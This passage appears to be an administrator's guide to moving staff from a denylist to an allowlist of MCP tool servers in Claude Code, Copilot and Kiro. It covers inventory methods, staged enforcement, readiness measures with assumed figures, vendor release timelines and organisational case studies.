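| 1. Record which servers people use | Nearly every managed machine reports, and the records include addresses and start commands |
| 2. Block known harmful servers | A test entry works in every client that staff use |
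| 3. Approve the common servers | Staff can find the approved servers, and reviewers answer requests within days |
| 4. Try the allowlist without enforcing it | The list covers nearly everything that most people use |
| 5. Enforce it for one group | Few blocks are mistakes, and staff know whom to contact |
| 6. Enforce it for everyone | The denylist stays in place for urgent removals |

The three clients differ in how many of these stages they support.

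| Stage | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot | Kiro |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Record use | Usage export with `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` | `telemetry` | No specific setting, but administrators can collect users' `mcp.json` files |
| Block harmful servers | `deniedMcpServers` | `deniedMcpServers` | No denylist |
| Offer approved servers | `managedMcpServers` | Registry, with the policy on "Allow all" | None |
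| Try the allowlist | `allowedMcpServers` alone, as a soft allowlist | None | None |
| Enforce for one group | Managed settings on that group's machines | `managed-settings.json` on that group's machines | Registry in one account's profile |
| Enforce for everyone | `allowedMcpServers` and `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` | `allowedMcpServers` | Registry in the organisation's profile |
| Remove a server urgently | `deniedMcpServers` | `deniedMcpServers` | Delete the registry entry |

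### Recording which servers people use

Claude Code can export usage records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting such data, and the setting in the table adds server and tool names. Copilot can do the same, but GitHub groups MCP server names with the agent's commands and tool inputs, so an organisation that collects the names also collects the inputs, which may contain source code or passwords.

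Turning on Copilot's telemetry can interrupt work. When an organisation applies managed Copilot settings, VS Code by default disables its integrations with Claude and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and its documentation lists telemetry among the settings that can cause this. Since version 1.147, an administrator can permit the two agents again, but Copilot's server lists won't apply to them.

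Usage records also omit servers that the client starts but the agent never calls, and a malicious local server can do damage at startup. The administrator can find these servers by using device-management software to read users' configuration files, such as `~/.claude.json` and each project's `.mcp.json`. The files contain the addresses and commands needed for list entries. They may also contain passwords, so the collection script should copy only the necessary fields.

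An organisation can also look for remote servers in its web traffic. Cloudflare searches for the addresses of known servers, host names that begin with `mcp.`, and paths such as `/mcp`. It also searches the contents of requests for the names of MCP messages, which reveals servers at ordinary-looking addresses. Cloudflare's gateway can log, redirect or block the matching traffic, so a company can begin by logging.

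Four weeks of records would miss a server that the finance team uses once a quarter, so it helps to ask each team about rare tasks before finishing the inventory.

### Blocking harmful servers and approving common ones

The administrator can compare the inventory with public malware records, such as OSV's, and deny any server that appears in both. They can then check that the entries work by denying a harmless made-up server on one machine per client. Kiro's only controls for tool servers are an off switch and a registry, so unless the administrator turns MCP off, they can't restrict its users' servers until the registry is ready.

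Reviewers can approve the most widely used servers first. In Claude Code, the administrator can supply the approved remote servers to everyone while people keep their own. If a user has a server with the same name, Claude Code uses the organisation's version and keeps the user's entry but doesn't use it, according to Anthropic. If the names match, a company can therefore move people from an unofficial GitHub server to the official one without asking them to edit anything. A user whose server is a different program with the same name would lose access to it, so the administrator should check the inventory for clashes.

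In Copilot, a company can fill a registry with approved servers and leave its policy on "Allow all". VS Code then shows the registry's servers as recommendations and blocks nothing.

This is also a good time to open the request process. Requests are still optional, so the organisation can use the first ones to learn how long reviews take while delays do little harm.

### Trying the list without blocking anything

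Software that controls which ordinary programs can run already supports the move from a denylist to an allowlist. Santa, which Google developed for its Macs, has a Monitor mode that lets unknown programs run and records them. North Pole Security, which now develops Santa, says most organisations use this mode to build their allowlist before they turn on Lockdown, which blocks unknown programs. The company's *Announcing Santa & Workshop 2026.6* also describes a "Ready for Lockdown" report in its management product.

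The server lists in Claude Code, Copilot and Kiro have no mode that records violations without blocking them, so a server that is missing from an active allowlist doesn't run. GitHub has one for its sandbox. On Windows, administrators can set `learningMode` to `allow`, which permits and records file and process access that the sandbox would otherwise block. Some separate products offer a similar choice for servers. For example, the *MCP Server Allowlist Policy* from Waxell, which sells controls for AI agents, can warn instead of block, although it identifies servers by name.

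Without such a mode, an administrator can run a script that applies the client's matching rules to each address and command in the inventory and lists those the draft allowlist would block. The administrator can then try the doubtful ones on a test machine with the draft policy.

Organisations that use Claude Code can also try a soft allowlist, which people can extend in their own settings. The administrator can collect these additions to see what the central list lacks. This is more disruptive than Monitor mode, since unlisted servers still disappear until people add them. It also gets staff used to approving their own servers, which the organisation will soon ask them to stop doing.

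### Measures of readiness

The most useful measure is the share of current use that approved servers already cover. Counting only servers or only uses can mislead the administrator, because losing one server may be enough to stop someone's work. If the list covers a share *c* of all uses and each person uses *k* servers, the share of people who keep access to all their servers is roughly *c* to the power *k*. With 85% coverage and four servers each, that is about half of the staff.

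That formula assumes that the missing servers are spread evenly across users. A few enthusiasts probably use many of them, so fewer people would lose access to a server than the formula gives. An administrator with a full inventory can count the affected people directly.

People who wait too long for a decision on a request may switch to a client that has no list, so waiting time matters, and the longest waits matter as much as the average. Another measure is the number of servers blocked in error, including approved servers whose start command doesn't exactly match its allowlist entry. Administrators need reports from users to count these blocks.

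### An example with assumed figures

Suppose a firm has 500 people who use agents, and each person uses four servers. That makes 2,000 uses, where one use means one person with one server. The inventory lists 180 different servers. The 60 most common account for 1,700 uses, and the other 120 account for 300.

Reviewers approve the 60 common servers. The firm then asks the people who use the other 120 what they need. Those users agree to drop 40 servers (60 uses) and to replace another 50 (140 uses) with approved servers that do the same job. Reviewers examine the remaining 30 (100 uses) and approve 25 of them (85 uses).

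| Point reached | Approved servers | Uses covered | People with everything they need |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Common servers approved | 60 | 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) | 52% |
| Unwanted and duplicate servers gone | 60 | 1,840 of 1,940 (95%) | 81% |
| Remaining servers reviewed | 85 | 1,925 of 1,940 (99%) | 97% |

The second step improves coverage a lot without new reviews. At three hours each, the firm's 90 reviews take 270 hours, while reviewing all 180 servers would have taken 540.

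The firm next enforces the list for a varied group of 50 people for two weeks. It will extend enforcement to more people only if there is at most one mistaken block per 100 people per week. The group reports three mistaken blocks, three times the limit, all because people typed `--yes` where the approved command has `-y`. The administrator adds the missing entries and repeats the trial, which produces one mistaken block, within the limit.

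That meets the limit, but it is weak evidence that the change worked. If the true rate were still three errors every two weeks, a two-week period would have one error or none about one time in five. Extending the trial to 150 people for another two weeks would give stronger evidence, since the old rate would produce about nine errors and the limit allows three.

Moving slowly also adds risk. In the earlier illustrative estimate, the denylist let through 1.2 harmful installations a year and the allowlist 0.48, a difference of 0.06 a month. Taking six months to switch would therefore add about 0.36 expected harmful installations, compared with having an effective allowlist at once. Enforcing the allowlist as soon as the common servers were approved would have avoided some of that risk, but about 240 people would have lost at least one server on the same day.

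### Enforcing the list

With Claude Code and Copilot, organisations can use device-management software to apply the allowlist to one group's machines first. Once the central list applies to everyone, an enterprise can let a team that isn't ready use its own list.

GitHub's older registry policy is harder to introduce gradually. GitHub says a change applies immediately to all developers in the enterprise, so a company that wants to move in steps has to set the policy separately for each organisation. In Kiro, an account's settings override the organisation's, so one team can start with a registry while others can still use any server. Kiro hides unlisted servers, including ones that users defined themselves, so those users need a warning first.

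VS Code's documentation recommends a pilot before a wider rollout. Administrators should record the client, account and machine for each test, try one approved task and one harmless action that the policy should block, and check what ran instead of relying on the agent's reply. They should also give developers a support contact.

A company that already restricts Copilot to a registry needs to copy its approved servers into a managed allowlist before turning the allowlist on, because the allowlist now overrides the registry in VS Code. If the company later deletes the allowlist, the registry restriction applies again, as long as the company has kept the registry running.

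Once everyone has an allowlist, the denylist is still the quickest way to block a server that a broad allowlist entry permits. Removing a server doesn't always affect existing sessions immediately. In Claude Code, an automated run keeps a server supplied through `managedMcpServers` until the run ends, even if the administrator has removed it. Kiro may take a day to detect a removal unless the user restarts the client.

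Microsoft has switches in both the client and the gateway for cutting off a server. It practises using them so that nobody has to learn how they work during an incident.

### How GitHub and Kiro changed their controls

GitHub offered a form of allowlist almost a year before it offered a denylist. Its *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) introduced the choice between "Allow all" and "Registry only". Until GitHub added the denylist, a company that wanted to block one harmful server had to approve every other server its staff needed.

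| Date | Change |
| :--- | :--- |
| 12 September 2025 | Companies can test "Registry only" in VS Code Insiders, the preview edition. The ordinary edition shows the registry but blocks nothing. |
| 28 October 2025 | Registry and allowlist controls reach JetBrains, Eclipse and Xcode in preview. |
| 18 November 2025 | The ordinary edition of VS Code enforces "Registry only". Visual Studio shows the registry but lets every server run. |
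| 16 April 2026 | Copilot's command-line client enforces the registry. |
| 1 July 2026 | The managed settings file becomes generally available for VS Code and the command-line client. |
| 27 July 2026 | The file also covers the Copilot app and cloud agent. |
| 6 August 2026 | GitHub adds allowlists and denylists of servers to the file. |

GitHub rolled out the September release in stages. Administrators could test blocking in the preview edition while most developers kept using the regular one. GitHub also promised that in October it would check local servers' commands, arguments and environment variables.

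GitHub missed that date, and its November release still checked only the names of local servers. It advised companies with strict requirements to put only remote servers in their registries (*MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*, 2025). GitHub extended the registry to the command line in 2026 (*Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists*), but in May its *Configure MCP server access for your organization or enterprise* still offered the same two choices.

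GitHub introduced the stricter checks through a different system, the managed-settings.json file. It opened the file to all enterprises (*Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available*, 2026), then extended it to the Copilot app and cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). In August, GitHub added server lists that match commands and arguments, but not environment variables. Companies could then start with a denylist.

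Kiro has supported tool servers since its launch, but at first administrators could only turn them on or off. By 11 March 2026, the date on Kiro's *Governance*, they could also specify an approved registry. In *Enterprise governance*, Yanchuleff, Rao and Satpati describe central control of servers as one of the most consistent requests from Kiro's enterprise customers. Some customers with strict compliance rules wanted this control before they would let most of their developers use Kiro.

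Kiro therefore went straight from all-or-nothing access to an allowlist, without a denylist in between. The open-source agent goose offers a similar choice. It installs any server by default, but an administrator can host a list of permitted commands and put its address in the `GOOSE_ALLOWLIST` environment variable. Setting the variable on one group's machines would be a simple way to run a pilot.

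### Organisations that have made the move

Few organisations have publicly described moving from a denylist to an allowlist. Microsoft, which calls the allowlist "our north star", appears to be partway through the move. Staff who connect to an unapproved server get a "friendly nudge" and a way to register it, which also improves the company's inventory of servers. One Microsoft manager says the company uses only vetted servers, but automatically detecting and blocking unknown ones is still a goal, so some unvetted servers are presumably still running.

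Microsoft also varies its controls by risk. In Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, staff can use trusted Microsoft servers in development environments straight away, while riskier servers have to pass reviews first. Microsoft reports that unapproved servers have become less common as the inventory has improved, but gives no figures or dates.

Cloudflare described its centrally managed servers in April 2026 but didn't say how many local servers staff had to give up, how long the change took or whether anyone objected.

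Pinterest required approval from the start. ByteByteGo's *How Pinterest Built a Production MCP Ecosystem* explains that only servers in the company's registry count as approved for production, and that the security team was involved from the first day. The rule covers production, so engineers may still be free to try other servers on their own machines. InfoQ reports that Pinterest's system saves thousands of hours a month, but that figure covers everything the agents do, so we can't tell from it whether approval slowed anyone down.

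No organisation seems to have published an account of enforcing an allowlist for tool servers and then abandoning it. Companies rarely publicise such reversals, so this is weak evidence that they don't happen.

The longest precedent is Google's control of ordinary programs. North Pole Security says Google ran its approach on more than 100,000 Macs for over a decade without breaking developers' workflows. This may be partly because developers could ask to leave the strict mode.

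### When to keep the denylist, and when to skip it

Some teams probably shouldn't move to an allowlist. Suppose 20 researchers each try three new servers a month. Reviewing those 60 servers at three hours each would take 180 hours, more than the 120 hours assumed earlier for a whole firm's allowlist. Coverage would stay low because the servers keep changing. Such a team may do better with a denylist and strong isolation, unless the organisation must follow rules that require an allowlist.

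Isolation can replace review only if it is strict. In Copilot, that means making the sandbox mandatory for local servers, with no exceptions. Even then, the sandbox may give servers access to the settings and caches of development tools, which can contain passwords or keys. The administrator can turn that access off, but some software builds may then fail until somebody grants access to the specific folders they need.

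Kiro added a similar control in preview on 17 November 2026 that lets administrators require sandboxing for local servers, according to Releasebot's *Kiro Release Notes*. For remote servers, the team should use accounts that can't reach sensitive data.

Organisations that haven't yet given their staff agents can skip the denylist stage. They have no servers in use that an allowlist would block, so they can set a short allowlist before they install the client and add servers as people ask for them. Requests will come quickly in the first weeks, so reviewers need to be ready on the first day. The administrator should also check a sample of machines beforehand, because some staff may have installed an agent on their own.
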